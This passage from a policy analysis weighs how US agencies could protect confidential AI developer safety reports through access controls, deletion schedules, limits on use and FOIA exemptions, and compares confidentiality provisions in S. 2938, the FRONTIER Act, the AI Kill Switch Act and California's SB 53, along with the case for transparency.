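#### Separated files and access logs

BIS could split each report into training, cluster and safety files, and give each analyst access to only one type. If 15 companies each submitted a report, a thief who stole a cluster analyst's login would get 15 of the 45 files. Separation would not help if the thief stole an administrator's login that opened every file.

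Dividing up the information would weaken analysis, because someone has to see the pieces together to notice, for example, that the developer with the most dangerous model also has the worst security. Replacing company names with codes would not solve this, because anyone who follows the industry could probably recognize a company from a detail such as a site in Ohio with 100,000 chips.

A useful access log would record who opened or copied each file and when, and administrators should not be able to alter it. With such a log, Commerce could have learned more about what the hackers read in 2023. It would also help Larkspur find out whether an official with ties to a competitor had opened its report. But logs cost money to keep, someone has to read them, and they do not record what a person remembered. BIS also could not always share them with Larkspur, since they might reveal an investigation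 of the company.

#### Deletion dates

Deleting files prevents them from being stolen later. BIS could delete the date of a training run soon after the run ends, but it might keep safety results for years to see whether a developer's predictions came true. Without firm deletion dates, old files pile up, as they did in the chemical security system.

Under federal records law, an agency may destroy records only on a schedule that the National Archives has approved, unless Congress provides otherwise. It also may not destroy a record to avoid a pending FOIA request. A promise to delete a report by a set date is therefore credible only if it rests on an approved schedule or a statute and covers backups and copies at other agencies.

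Deletion also destroys evidence. If a model caused a disaster, investigators would want to know what its developer had told the government two years earlier and what officials had done about it.

#### Limits on use

A law could let the Bureau of Industry and Security use AI reports for national defense and public safety but bar other agencies from using them to regulate or sue the company that submitted them. This would address firms' fear that their reports will be used against them, which led some to give the Census Bureau worse answers after 1961. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already treats cyber threat reports this way.

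A badly written limit on how agencies use AI submissions would give a company immunity for any violation it reported. The rule for critical infrastructure avoids this by protecting only the government's copy, so an agency can still prove a violation with evidence it gets elsewhere. A sensible law would also make exceptions for crimes and imminent danger.

Restrictions are harder to design for procurement. A Pentagon buyer who knew how efficiently Larkspur used its chips could press it for a lower price, and Larkspur would have good reason to object. But according to the Federal Register notice, one purpose of the 2024 proposal was to determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defense. Banning buyers from using any of the submitted information would defeat that purpose. Congress could let buyers see security findings but not cost and efficiency figures.

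### Confidentiality clauses in current bills

#### Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would let the Secretary of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no confidentiality clause, no FOIA exemption and no limits on who in government may use the material.

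The bill calls for "classified testing", and Exemption 1 would cover any results that officials properly classified. Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would protect much of the rest, but section 705(d) of the DPA would not apply. This is a serious gap, since a thief who took the weights from the department could run the model without breaking into the developer's network. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025.

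#### FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, covers handling in much more detail. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive confidential reports of critical safety incidents and, usually every three months, large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The Under Secretary would have to protect these reports from unauthorized access and limit them to staff with "a specific need to know". Section 4, which sets up the reports, includes fines for developers but no penalty for an official who discloses a report.

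PolicyRisk, which summarizes legislation, describes a FOIA exemption for assessment reports and supporting materials submitted to the Under Secretary. Licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers and write these reports. Section 4 has no separate FOIA exemption for incident reports. If the assessment exemption does not cover them, the government would have to justify withholding them mainly under Exemption 4, and information about an accident may not count as commercial.

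State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident and risk reports too. The need-to-know rule in section 4 binds only the Under Secretary, and FOIA does not govern state offices. Each state's copy could therefore be subject to that state's public-records law, unless another part of the act or a federal regulation prevented that.

Developers would also have to hire outside auditors, but could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditors to review material on site. The bill is unclear about which version of the audit report developers would have to submit. One provision requires them to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy. Another requires an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which seems to include the audit report. Congress should settle this because the unredacted report would be more attractive to thieves.

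LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill's latest action as its July 23, 2026 referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

#### AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain entities to maintain a way to shut down certain technology. That act also protects critical infrastructure information, but the protection would not cover reports that the government compelled.

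#### California's approach

California's SB 53 resolves the question that section 4 of the FRONTIER Act leaves open by expressly exempting developers' critical safety incident reports from the state's public-records law. It also exempts their assessments of risk from internal use and certain reports by employees. The exemption does not depend on whether an incident is commercial.

California's need-to-know rule for the internal-use assessments is worded almost exactly like the one in the FRONTIER Act. But a state exemption cannot protect a federal agency's copy, so if California sent an incident report to Commerce, a requester could ask Commerce for it under FOIA.

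### The case against more secrecy

Every new exemption also hides what the government does with the information. If BIS received Larkspur's water-pump finding and ignored it, the public might learn of the warning only after an attack. Officials may use secrecy to protect themselves. The government has withheld even the finished AI testing framework it had already shown to companies.

Concerns about restricted handling predate AI. When Congress exempted critical infrastructure information from FOIA in 2002, Senator Patrick Leahy called the exemption the most severe weakening of FOIA in the act's history. Critics feared that companies would use it to hide hazards from people living nearby. Supporters replied that companies would not describe their weaknesses to the government if competitors, lawyers and attackers could read the descriptions. Their argument is weaker for mandatory AI reports,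 though companies can still choose how frankly to answer.

Public summaries are the most direct remedy. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a high-level summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report, and to describe and justify the redactions. Readers could at least see when a developer had failed part of its audit. But developers would make the redactions themselves and have an interest in removing too much, so someone with the full text needs to check them.

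**Aggregate reports** would work less well in such a small industry. From 2028, the FRONTIER Act would require an annual report to Congress and the president with anonymized totals of safety incidents. If only two companies had incidents and the report gave a total of five, a company that had two would know the other had three. The Under Secretary could avoid this by leaving out small totals, but that might leave little to publish. California will face the same difficulty with the annual summaries its law requires from 2027.

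A law can also require officials to explain what they withhold. For one category of unclassified nuclear information, 42 U.S.C. 2168 requires the Secretary of Energy to prepare a quarterly report that anyone can request. The report must identify the information the department protected, justify the decision and show that the department withheld no more than necessary. A similar duty for AI reports would let outsiders challenge a protected category that had grown too broad without seeing the information in it.

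Federal law generally gives inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, access to all of their agency's records, including confidential submissions. Commerce's inspector general could read Larkspur's finding, check the access logs and publish an account of whether BIS acted, leaving out the prompts. A new confidentiality statute should state that it does not limit this access, since an agency might otherwise cite the statute to refuse an inspector general's request.

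Inspectors general depend on the president for their jobs, however, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Congress can provide a second check through its own committees and the Government Accountability Office. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would send Congress every emergency order restricting a model and require the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether the private assessors were independent of the AI industry.
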